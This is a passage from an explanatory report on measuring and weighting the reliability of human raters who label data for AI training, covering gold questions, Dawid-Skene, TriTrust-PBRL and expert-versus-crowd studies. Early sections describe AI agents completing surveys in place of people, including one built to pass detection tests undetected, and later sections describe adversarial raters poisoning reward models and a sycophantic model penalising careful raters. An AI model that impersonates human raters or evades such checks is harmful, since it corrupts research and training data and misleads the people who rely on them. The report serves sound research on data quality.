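| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. MTurk, where Anthropic recruited some of its raters in 2022, was by far the worst, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. People at home may fail because they paste text or look things up, so a failure doesn't always mean that an agent took the survey. But the suspect responses changed the results. Participants who failed rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical, averaging 2.47 against 1.04 for those who passed. Excluding the failures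 on MTurk lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's.

Prolific's own study found less of a problem, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific paid for the study and used its own detector, which made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check these claims because Prolific has not given them access to the detector. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' figures. Both studies found MTurk was far worse than the rest.

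The lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. His team also gave the survey to three AI chatbots, which did better than the human participants on nearly every measure. A check on the quality of answers can therefore remove careless people and crude bots, but a good language model will pass it.

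Even the five effective tests depend partly on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues asked one expert, who had full knowledge of the tests, to design an agent. The tests never caught the final version, although the expert did not try to get it past reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to finish a survey that paid $1 and took people 8.2 minutes, so using it on such surveys would lose money. AI labelling pays better. GlobalLogic's super raters started at $21 an hour, or $7.88 for 22.5 minutes. The agent's costs could be different on a labelling task, and someone who wanted to influence a model wouldn't need to make a profit.

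Zhang and colleagues studied survey panels, and their tests may work less well at labelling firms. Their most effective test requires typing, but a rater can choose the better of two answers with one click. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks that answer would probably leave little trace. If many raters consulted the same chatbot, they would agree more often, even where the chatbot was wrong.

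Identity checks still help against large-scale automation. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. To find out who is working after enrolment, a firm has to monitor the work itself. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, required one worker to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

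Closer surveillance burdens honest raters. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data-protection law, alleging that Outlier subjects its workers to extensive tracking and invasive biometric checks. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, presents a ChatGPT analysis, according to which the evidence of tracking is compelling but the biometric allegations need further investigation.

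## How is a rater's reliability measured and turned into weight?

A firm that knows who its raters are still has to find out how often each one is right. It can compare a rater's answers with known answers, with other raters' answers, or with the predictions of a model in training. A formula can then turn the estimated reliability into a weight, so that more reliable raters' judgements count for more.

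### Gold questions

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of gold questions that a rater answers correctly. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 right, the estimated accuracy is 80%, but 20 questions are a small sample. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%, so the rater could be only a little better than a coin or could be excellent. The standard error halves only when the number of questions quadruples, and getting it down to two points would take 400 questions.

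Platforms have nevertheless made decisions about people on samples of this size. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes how CrowdFlower, a labelling platform of the 2010s, sorted its workers into three levels by their accuracy on earlier tasks, a simple reputation score. New workers on the researchers' task also had to score at least 70% on a quiz to continue. If such a quiz had 20 questions with two possible answers each, about 6% of people who guessed would pass, as would 25% of raters whose true accuracy was 60%. Of raters whose true accuracy was 80%, 9% would fail.

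Advice differs on how many gold questions to use. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker supplies, or 20 for 400 labels. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) cites a recommendation of 10–20% of all questions, or 40 to 80 in a batch of 400. Each gold question adds to the cost, since the firm pays for an answer it already has. But if the firm keeps reusing a small set, workers start to recognise the questions and may share the answers.

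The answer key can also be wrong. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on a system that writes image captions, used CrowdFlower with gold questions chosen as clear examples. Workers still consistently missed a few of them, and the study revised or removed those. It then added new gold questions from those on which all three raters had agreed, as CrowdFlower's documentation suggested. This takes little effort, but any mistake that the three raters shared becomes part of the answer key.

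Reliability is harder to measure for preference labels, because most comparisons of two chatbot answers have no agreed correct choice. A firm can write gold questions in which one answer is plainly better, but these test only easy cases. A rater who gets 95% of them right may do much worse when both answers are plausible.

### From accuracy to weight

Suppose that one of two answers, A or B, is better, and that each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. Rater $i$ picks the better answer with probability $p_i$, whichever one it is, and independently of the other raters. If A is better, a vote for A from this rater has probability $p_i$. If B is better, the same vote has probability $1-p_i$. Each vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount:

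$$\frac{P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{B is better} \mid \text{votes})} = \prod_{i \text{ votes A}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \prod_{j \text{ votes B}} \frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so every rater adds a fixed weight to one side:

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The answer with the larger total is the more probable one, so under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) attributes this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

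A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five 60% raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% rater narrowly outvotes them, with a 54% chance of being right. A sixth 60% rater raises the group's total to 2.43, which is enough to outvote the 90% rater. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20. As *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, reversing the answers of someone who is consistently wrong makes them as useful as the answers of someone who is consistently right.

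The formula needs the raters' true accuracies, and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) claims optimality only for that case. When accuracies are estimated from gold questions, the sampling error carries over into the weights. For the rater who got 16 out of 20 right, shifting the estimate by one standard error either way gives weights from 0.90 to 2.08. A rater with 20 out of 20 would get an infinite weight and could overrule any number of colleagues. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record, which lowers the perfect scorer's weight to 3.04.

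Errors in the answer key distort the weights too. *Towards Group Learning* shows that if a fallible judge is right with probability $p_j$ and a rater with probability $p_e$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $p_jp_e + (1-p_j)(1-p_e)$. A rater who is right 90% of the time, marked against a key that is also 90% accurate, appears to be right 82% of the time, and the rater's weight drops from 2.20 to 1.52. The low agreement of 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers in 2022 therefore partly reflects the researchers' own errors. If the researchers were right 80% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right about 72% of the time.

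Independence between raters matters most for security. If a rater who is right 60% of the time operates ten accounts that all vote the same way, the accounts have a combined weight of 4.05 and easily outvote a rater who is right 90% of the time, even though they reflect only one person's judgement, which has a weight of 0.41. Ten honest raters who all consult the same chatbot cause a similar problem.

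### Estimating reliability without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was the patient record, where the patient's true response may not be available. Their method alternates between estimating the answers from the raters' current reliabilities and estimating the reliabilities from the current answers. *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, software documentation from the labelling company Toloka, describes the same two steps.

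In the invented example below, five raters compare the same six pairs of answers:

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

The calculation starts by comparing each rater's answers with the majority's. Ana and Ben match the majority on five comparisons out of six, or 83%, and the other three raters match it on four, or 67%. The log-odds formula then gives Ana and Ben a weight of 1.61 each and the others 0.69 each.

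With these weights, the result of comparison 6 changes from A to B. Ana and Ben's votes for B add up to 3.22 and the three votes for A add up to 2.08, which makes the probability of B 76%. The method then recalculates each rater's reliability, weighting each answer by its probability, so on comparison 6 Ana's vote for B counts as 0.76 of a correct answer and Cleo's vote for A counts as 0.24. This raises Ana and Ben to 92% and lowers the others to 55%. Another round gives 99% and 50%, which leaves Cleo, Dan and Eva with almost no weight.

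The example uses one accuracy figure per rater. The full method estimates a table of error rates for each rater $j$, where the entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater answers $k$ when the truth is $t$. It can therefore distinguish a rater who declares too many ties from one who makes random mistakes. If $\pi_t$ is the overall frequency of answer $t$, and $y_{ij}$ is what rater $j$ said about comparison $i$, the probability that $t$ is the right answer to comparison $i$ is proportional to

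$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

The Dawid-Skene method works only if enough raters label the same questions. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested it on four public datasets. In one, 164 workers between them answered 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With five labels per question, the method got 89.9% right and a simple majority vote got 84.5%. With only two, the method got 75.7% and the majority vote 76.9%, because there was too little evidence about each worker. On a dataset where the workers were nearly always right, the method made almost no difference.

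Ueda and colleagues also found workers who had answered a great many questions with accuracy no better than about chance. In two of the four datasets, the busiest workers tended to be slightly less accurate. The number of tasks a rater has completed is therefore a poor substitute for measured accuracy.

### When most raters share an error

In the table, Cleo, Dan and Eva were each wrong on half the comparisons, but comparison 6 was the only one that all three got wrong. Suppose instead that they are all wrong on the same half, perhaps because all three prefer the longer answer. They all choose the worse answer on comparisons 1, 3 and 6, and every rater chooses the better one on the rest.

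The majority label now always matches these three raters' label, so their estimated accuracy is 100% and Ana and Ben's is 50%, the reverse of the truth. Nothing in the data can reveal the error. More rounds of calculation don't help, since the estimates have already settled. A better search for the best fit wouldn't help either, because the labels are 64 times as probable if the three are perfect and the other two are guessing as they are under the true explanation.

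Gold questions can reveal a bias toward longer answers if they include some comparisons where the longer answer is worse; the Dawid-Skene method cannot. Gold questions supply a few outside facts and the Dawid-Skene method uses all the other labels, so the two complement each other. The Dawid-Skene method also cannot recognise when one rater's labels copy another's. Ana and Ben reached nearly 100% partly because they always agreed with each other, and two accounts belonging to one person would do the same.

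### Trust values that can turn negative

Preference training usually gives each comparison to only one rater, which leaves nothing for the Dawid-Skene method to compare. A reward model can fill the gap, since it learns from everybody's labels and makes a prediction for every pair. TriTrust-PBRL, a method published in January 2026, uses these predictions to learn how far to trust each rater. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods to which RLHF belongs. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add one number to the Bradley-Terry formula, the trust value $\alpha_k$ of rater $k$:

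$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A 0.8 higher than B and the rater's trust value is 1, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 69%, as in ordinary training. With a trust value of 0, the chance is 50% whatever the gap in scores, so the rater's labels have no effect on the reward model. With a trust value of −1, the chance is 31%, and a vote for B counts as evidence for A.

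Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together. Each label changes the rater's trust in proportion to the reward gap multiplied by the prediction error. If the reward model scores A 0.8 above B and the rater's trust value is 1, a vote for A raises trust by 0.25 units and a vote for B lowers it by 0.55. A rater who picks A 69% of the time therefore stays at 1 on average. A rater who chooses at random drifts towards zero, and one who usually picks B falls below zero.

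The formula depends only on the product of trust and reward gap, so its predictions stay the same if every trust value and every reward changes sign. It is therefore impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the reward model has learned the right behaviour or its exact opposite. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust for everyone and no reward gaps. The first training step then amounts to an equal vote, and the larger side decides the direction. The result is correct only if raters who judge honestly and well outnumber those who consistently report the opposite (the reliable-majority condition). Raters who guess hardly affect this condition, because their labels favour neither side.

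Hosseini and colleagues simulated four raters who each labelled 256 pairs that nobody else saw, and repeated each test 200 times. They counted how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction:

| Raters | Start with no reward gaps | Large random start |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

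With the recommended start, the method follows the majority even when the majority is lying. The random start did better in the last case only because it often ignored the majority, which also made it fail when the majority was honest. The researchers tested every possible mixture of ten raters. When reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, the method got the direction right about 99% of the time. When the two groups were equal, its accuracy was close to chance, and when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones, the direction reversed.

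Every simulated rater supplied the same number of labels, so these tests don't show whether the majority that matters is one of raters or of labels. The opening vote weights every label equally, which suggests that it is a majority of labels. If so, a few adversaries who each supply many labels could outvote a larger number of honest raters. In Anthropic's 2022 project, a small group of workers produced most of the data.

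In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time with three reliable raters and one adversary. PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on, weights all labels equally and almost never succeeded. RIME, which was designed to filter out individual bad labels but not to handle systematic liars, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. When a rater who guessed replaced the adversary, all the methods learned the task and the differences between them shrank.

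A rater who consistently lies can be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, training with two reliable raters, two guessers and one consistent liar gave a score of 533. Replacing the liar with a third guesser gave 263. A version of TriTrust-PBRL that used Dawid-Skene error rates instead of signed trust also learned to walk, but more slowly, and its score levelled off at around 850, compared with about 950 for the original.

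These results depend on adversaries always behaving the same way. Hosseini and colleagues also simulated an adversary that lied on only some of the labels. Its trust value settled near zero when it reversed half of them and was slightly positive when it reversed a quarter. The reward model still learned the right direction in every run because the other three raters were reliable. But a rater who lies only about one company or one political question would presumably keep nearly full trust, since each rater has a single trust value for all subjects. All the raters were simulated, and none of the experiments involved a language model.

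### Weighting raters in language-model training

Two recent methods have brought the same idea to language models and tested it on the labels of real people. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate for every preference label the probability $w$ that it is correct. The estimate combines the rater's reliability $\eta$ with the probability $p$ that the model in training currently gives to the rater's choice being the better one. Their formula looks simplest in log-odds:

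$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The model thus acts as another rater with its own log-odds weight. If a rater with 90% reliability makes a choice the model gives only a 20% probability, the label still has a 69% chance of being correct. For a rater with 60% reliability and a model probability of 10%, the chance is 14%, so training mostly pushes the model toward the opposite choice. The rater's reliability is updated to the average $w$ of their labels.

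This works with one label per comparison, but raters lose weight for disagreeing with the model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model were badly misaligned. If the model is already sycophantic, a careful rater who marks flattering answers down will at first appear unreliable.

Cao and colleagues ran their most relevant test on MultiPref, a public dataset with labels from 227 people. They compared their method with ordinary direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against reference answers. Their method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a smaller Mistral model. The gains were similar with a different judge model.

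Their best-known result, a seven-point gain in win rate for Mistral, is weaker evidence for weighting raters because the dataset didn't record who made each label. The researchers treated all labels as coming from one imaginary rater, and the gain came from discounting suspect labels. It also depended on the starting reliability. The value they chose, 0.9, gave a win rate of 35.5%, compared with about 31% for the three other values they tried and 28.5% for ordinary training.

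In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid-Skene method to comparisons judged by several people before training. They then give more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. When raters are equally reliable, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51, so the adjustment is fairly mild. They drop comparisons that the method classes as ties, and the share of these on MultiPref grew from 12% to 29%.

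Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, 32 of 36 benchmark scores improved, 15 of them significantly, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 points. Some of the largest gains came from fixing training runs that had gone wrong. In one, a Llama model's win rate on difficult questions rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it had scored before any of this training. In a more typical run on MultiPref, the score on the same questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. In a separate test, the researchers got about half of that gain, reaching 45.2%, by removing the comparisons that raters had felt least sure about, without estimating anyone's reliability.

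Sampling error also affects reliability scores. Huang and colleagues investigated the MultiPref raters with the lowest scores and found that most had labelled very few comparisons. A scheme that removed everyone below a cutoff would have removed these raters because they were new.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by their self-consistency, for instance when the same question comes up again later, in different words or with the answers in a different order. An honest person with unusual tastes would not be weighted less for being in a minority. But someone who lied consistently would get a perfect score, so the method helps detect carelessness and does little against manipulation.

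The methods that estimate reliability from agreement all assume that each comparison has one true preference. This assumption is reasonable for factual errors but much less so for tone, humour or politics, where a rater who often disagrees with the rest may want something different. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating raters' judgements as evidence and treating them as having authority. Weighting by reliability fits with treating judgements as evidence. It is much harder to justify giving less weight to raters who disagree if people's preferences ought to count because the model will affect them.

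It is uncertain whether any leading laboratory weights its raters this way. Huang and colleagues write that most RLHF frameworks ignore differences in reliability, but they are describing published methods, and laboratories disclose little about their own. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report use of such weighting in a released model, and both teams tested models with no more than eight billion parameters. Toloka's tool makes the calculation easy to obtain, but a laboratory also needs lasting rater IDs to use it. HelpSteer2, the other dataset that Huang and colleagues used, has none, so they had to treat each label's position in the list as if it identified a person.

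## Do vetted annotators produce more reliable labels than open crowds?

Vetted annotators label more reliably than open crowds on tasks that need subject knowledge or careful reading, such as judging a translation. On simple tasks, labels from several ordinary people per item can match an expert's. The evidence is weakest for preference labels, because there is usually no correct answer to check them against, and even trained people often disagree about which of two outputs is better.

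Many of the comparisons measure reliability by agreement, and raw agreement can mislead. If two raters each call 90% of outputs safe, they will agree on 82% of outputs even if both label at random. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, from the observed agreement, $P_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the two raters who agree on 82% of outputs have a kappa of 0. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is interpreted in much the same way.

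Labels with a low kappa can still be useful. Suppose a question has two equally common answers, and two raters are each right with probability $p$ and err independently. Their kappa is then $(2p-1)^2$. A kappa of 0.2 corresponds to raters who are right 72% of the time, and the majority of five such raters is right 87% of the time. This calculation applies only to questions that have a right answer.

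### Simple labels

In the classic comparison, *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues gave MTurk workers five language tasks that experts had already labelled, with ten workers per item. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, it took on average four non-expert labels per headline to match the quality of one expert's label. The 7,000 labels for this task cost $2.

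In another task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of ten workers matched the experts' answer on about 90% of the 800 questions. Ueda and colleagues later tested the Dawid-Skene method on the same questions.

The crowd did well because errors that differ from person to person partly cancel out. If each worker is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 84% of the time and the majority of five 90%. An expert who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as the majority of five such workers, and is cheaper if they charge less than five times as much per label.

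Applying the 2008 result to today's crowds is risky. Snow and colleagues' workers had no chatbot to consult, whereas 41% of the MTurk participants that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 failed at least one check for AI agents.

### Factual claims

Checking a news story takes more knowledge than rating a headline's emotions, but a crowd can still do well if it is large enough. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through MTurk, who saw only the headline and opening sentence and rated how accurate they seemed.

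The average rating of a small group of laypeople, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. The fact-checkers often disagreed, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. But the laypeople did no research, while the fact-checkers had read the articles.

The crowd did much worse in a more recent comparison on MTurk. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) examined four public datasets whose labels record whether a generated text is consistent with a source text. Four language models relabelled 640 items. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, then independently judged the 222 items on which the models' combined answer differed from the original label. Three MTurk workers labelled each of 400 items.

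The experts agreed on 75.7% of the disputed items before discussing them, with a kappa of 0.49. The MTurk workers agreed 60.5% of the time across all their items, but their kappa was only 0.07 because, given how often they used each of the two labels, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance. On the disputed items, their kappa was zero. Nahum and colleagues had already reviewed the workers' written explanations and rejected many poor submissions.

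The two studies are compatible. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of whole groups, which can produce a fairly accurate verdict even when individual judgements are weak, while Nahum and colleagues had only three workers per item. Nahum and colleagues' task also depends on small details, since one wrong date makes a summary inconsistent. They say that they chose crowdworkers from the less selective end of the market, and that trained workers would probably perform somewhere between these workers and the experts.

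The two experts also had an advantage in the comparison because they had co-written the paper and knew the guidelines well. They checked only the items on which the models had disputed the original label, so they would have missed any mistake that the models and the original annotators shared. The study is good evidence that untrained MTurk workers did this task badly, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap.

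Nahum and colleagues estimated that 6% to 21% of the original labels in their samples were wrong, depending on the dataset. Correcting these labels changed how nine AI models ranked, with GPT-4 rising from third to first and a small model falling from second to eighth.

### Judging generated text

Open crowds have the most trouble with long or fluent text. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer asked MTurk workers and English teachers to rate short stories written either by people or by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The teachers rated the human stories higher, but the MTurk workers failed to distinguish the two kinds, even when the researchers admitted only workers with strict platform qualifications. The workers did better when they saw a human story and a machine story side by side, so part of the problem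 was that they had nothing to compare each story with.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in translation. Professional translators marked each error in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from the best systems in a 2020 competition. Crowdworkers' scores ranked the same systems substantially differently. Unlike the crowd, the translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic measures of translation quality agreed with the translators better than the crowd did.

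Marking every error is more careful than giving a single score, and that alone could explain the difference. But Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and crowdworkers score translations on the same simple scale, and the professionals' scores still came closer to the detailed error counts. Expertise itself therefore seems to have helped. The finding may not carry over to judging chatbot answers in one's own language, which doesn't require knowing two languages.

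The largest recent test of this kind is CrowdRAG-25, a collection of 47,320 judgements that Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model writes an answer from documents that a search engine has found. Five Prolific workers judged each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow and which was better overall. People wrote some of the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the others, each about 250 words long.

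The 420 workers had been screened, so they were not strictly an open crowd. Each had English as a first language, lived in an English-speaking country, had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 99%. Their average alpha was still only 0.19. To improve this, Gienapp and colleagues estimated each worker's competence with MACE, a statistical method related to Dawid-Skene, and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring quarter. They also tried setting aside the 290 pairs on which the five workers mostly failed to reach a majority.

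| Workers included | All pairs | Without the hard pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| All workers | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Without the lowest-scoring quarter | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Dropping workers raised agreement more than dropping hard pairs did, which suggests that a small group of workers caused much of the disagreement and that approval rates had not identified them. But both steps raise agreement almost by definition, because MACE gives low scores to people who disagree with the others, and the hard pairs were the ones workers had disagreed on. The rise from 0.19 to 0.48 therefore doesn't show that the remaining labels were more accurate.

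To check for mistakes shared by the crowd, three of the researchers judged 30 of the hard pairs themselves. They didn't agree reliably either, with an alpha of 0.03 compared with −0.07 for the crowd, and they more often answered that neither text was better. On these pairs, an expert would have added little except more ties. Thirty pairs is a small sample, and because they all came from the hardest fifth, they don't show whether the crowd was right about the rest.

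The design of the rating task can matter as much as the choice of raters. When other workers rated single answers on a four-point scale instead of comparing two, alpha reached only 0.21, even after the correction for competence. Agreement also varied with the criterion. Before any correction, alpha was 0.28 when workers judged which answer covered more of the topic and 0.11 when they judged which had the more consistent style.

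### Preference labels

In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), Arena's developers compared its open crowd of voters with experts. They sampled 160 votes on GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B and 160 on GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Experts judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them, and checked facts on the web, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Voters agreed with the experts about 73% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 79% to 90% of the time.

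The voters therefore came fairly close to the experts. But GPT-4 Turbo was clearly stronger than either of its opponents, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. Leading models in 2026 are much closer in ability, and a voter who doesn't check facts may be a poorer judge of two good answers. The votes also came from ordinary visitors, so the comparison doesn't show how well Arena would withstand people trying to distort the ranking.

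*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiPref, the dataset on which two teams tested reliability weighting. MultiPref has four labels for each of about 10,000 comparisons, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with expertise in the subject. Researchers can therefore see where the two groups disagree about the same pair of answers, but not which group is right, since the experts' labels are also preferences. To learn whether the experts' labels were worth their higher cost, researchers would need an outside test, such as training one model on each group's labels and checking both models' answers for errors.

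Education and training don't remove disagreement about preferences. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science graduate students labeled 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 dataset after an hour of interactive training. Two students judged each comparison and could choose either answer or neither. They made the same choice 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretation, so clearer instructions might have raised agreement.

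The same students also rated each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5, at a different time. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time. The students were hardly more consistent with themselves across the two formats than with one another. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that few comparisons were ambiguous in both formats, so removing a fixed list of difficult items would not solve the problem.

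Expertise should matter more when an answer gives professional advice. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to 25 questions in each field. Language models acting as judges chose the same answer as the dietitians 68% of the time and the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The models of 2024 were poor substitutes for these professionals, though current models may do better. The result doesn't measure how often laypeople would have agreed with the professionals.

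### Which part of vetting helps?

Vetted annotators usually know more than open-crowd workers, have passed a test, earn more and take longer. Researchers also often compare one expert with several crowdworkers.

The German sentiment study *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It compares four sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from restaurant reviews. Annotators had to identify what each opinion was about, such as food or service, and whether it was positive or negative. Prolific workers with at least a secondary education labelled 200 sentences each for £9 an hour. Three students labelled each sentence, and the language model Gemma 3 labelled each one five times. In both cases, the study used the majority label.

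The expert was a doctoral student who worked alone and started from labels they had helped curate in an earlier project. The expert accepted 1,333 labels, revised 92 and removed 10. Someone reviewing finished labels, especially familiar ones, may leave in mistakes that someone labeling from scratch would not make. Any difference between the expert's labels and the students' could therefore come from expertise, the number of people or the starting point.

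Donhauser and colleagues use a better test than agreement alone. They train models on each group's labels and test them on another 924 sentences, which two experienced annotators labelled separately before resolving their differences. The models' performance measures how useful each group's labels are for training.

Across the studies, expertise had the clearest effect when raters needed knowledge that wasn't in the text. The translation study comes closest to isolating this effect, because professionals and crowdworkers used the same scale. Expertise made little measurable difference when two answers were nearly equal, as in the hard pairs of CrowdRAG-25.

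Screening by platform record seems to be weak. An approval rate above 99% did not ensure agreement in CrowdRAG-25, and strict qualifications did not help MTurk workers judge stories. A high approval rate mainly shows that past clients accepted the work, and clients who can't tell good labels from bad will accept both. There is also no clear evidence that OpenAI's more demanding test for InstructGPT helped, since raters hired without it agreed with one another slightly more often. Screening by performance on the actual task has better support. Nahum and colleagues found that MTurk workers who had done more of the task produced better labels, although they remained inconsistent. Practice may explain this, but some of the poorer workers may also have left sooner.

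None of these studies varied pay by itself, and pay can't be compared across them because the tasks differ too much. Snow and colleagues got good labels for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The CrowdRAG-25 workers earned $13.20 an hour and agreed far less, but their task was much harder. Pay probably affects label quality partly through the time raters spend. The CrowdRAG-25 workers averaged 100 seconds per pair to read about 500 words and answer seven questions. Arena's experts spent two or three times as long on each comparison, and the researchers who served as experts in several studies had a personal reason to be careful. Some of the experts' apparent advantage could therefore come from time and motivation, which a firm can also buy from ordinary raters.

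The number of raters per item is the easiest of these factors to change, and its effect is predictable if the raters' errors are independent. It is also the factor preference training uses least, because developers usually collect only one label per comparison. No other labels can then offset a rater's mistake, so choosing the rater well matters more than it did in Snow and colleagues' tasks.

### When agreement hides a shared error

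Adding raters can't correct a mistake that every rater makes. Suppose again that each rater is right 75% of the time, but that 15% of the questions mislead everybody, perhaps because the wrong answer is longer and sounds more confident. On the other questions, each rater is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Raters per item | Majority right if all errors are independent | Majority right if 15% of questions mislead everyone |
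|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| 7 | 93% | 85% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 85% |

The shared errors also raise agreement. Every rater has the same accuracy, but two raters in the first group agree on 62.5% of two-choice questions, while two in the second agree on about 82%. A buyer who chose the group with higher agreement would get the less accurate majority vote.

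Training can produce this kind of error. In the German sentiment study, two of the students misunderstood the guidelines in the same way. When a sentence mentioned only the food and the service, they labelled the other categories as neutral instead of leaving them blank. If both had worked on the same sentences, they would have agreed and outvoted the third student. Donhauser and colleagues kept the mistaken labels because they considered the error common and instructive. An ambiguous instruction could mislead vetted raters just as easily, and a small team that trains together has fewer chances to notice the mistake.

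Discussion can also inflate agreement, as it may have done in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings. When the experts in Nahum and colleagues' study discussed their differences, their kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85. The discussion may well have corrected real mistakes, since each expert could point out details the other had missed, but the pre-discussion kappa of 0.49 is the one to compare with the crowd's.

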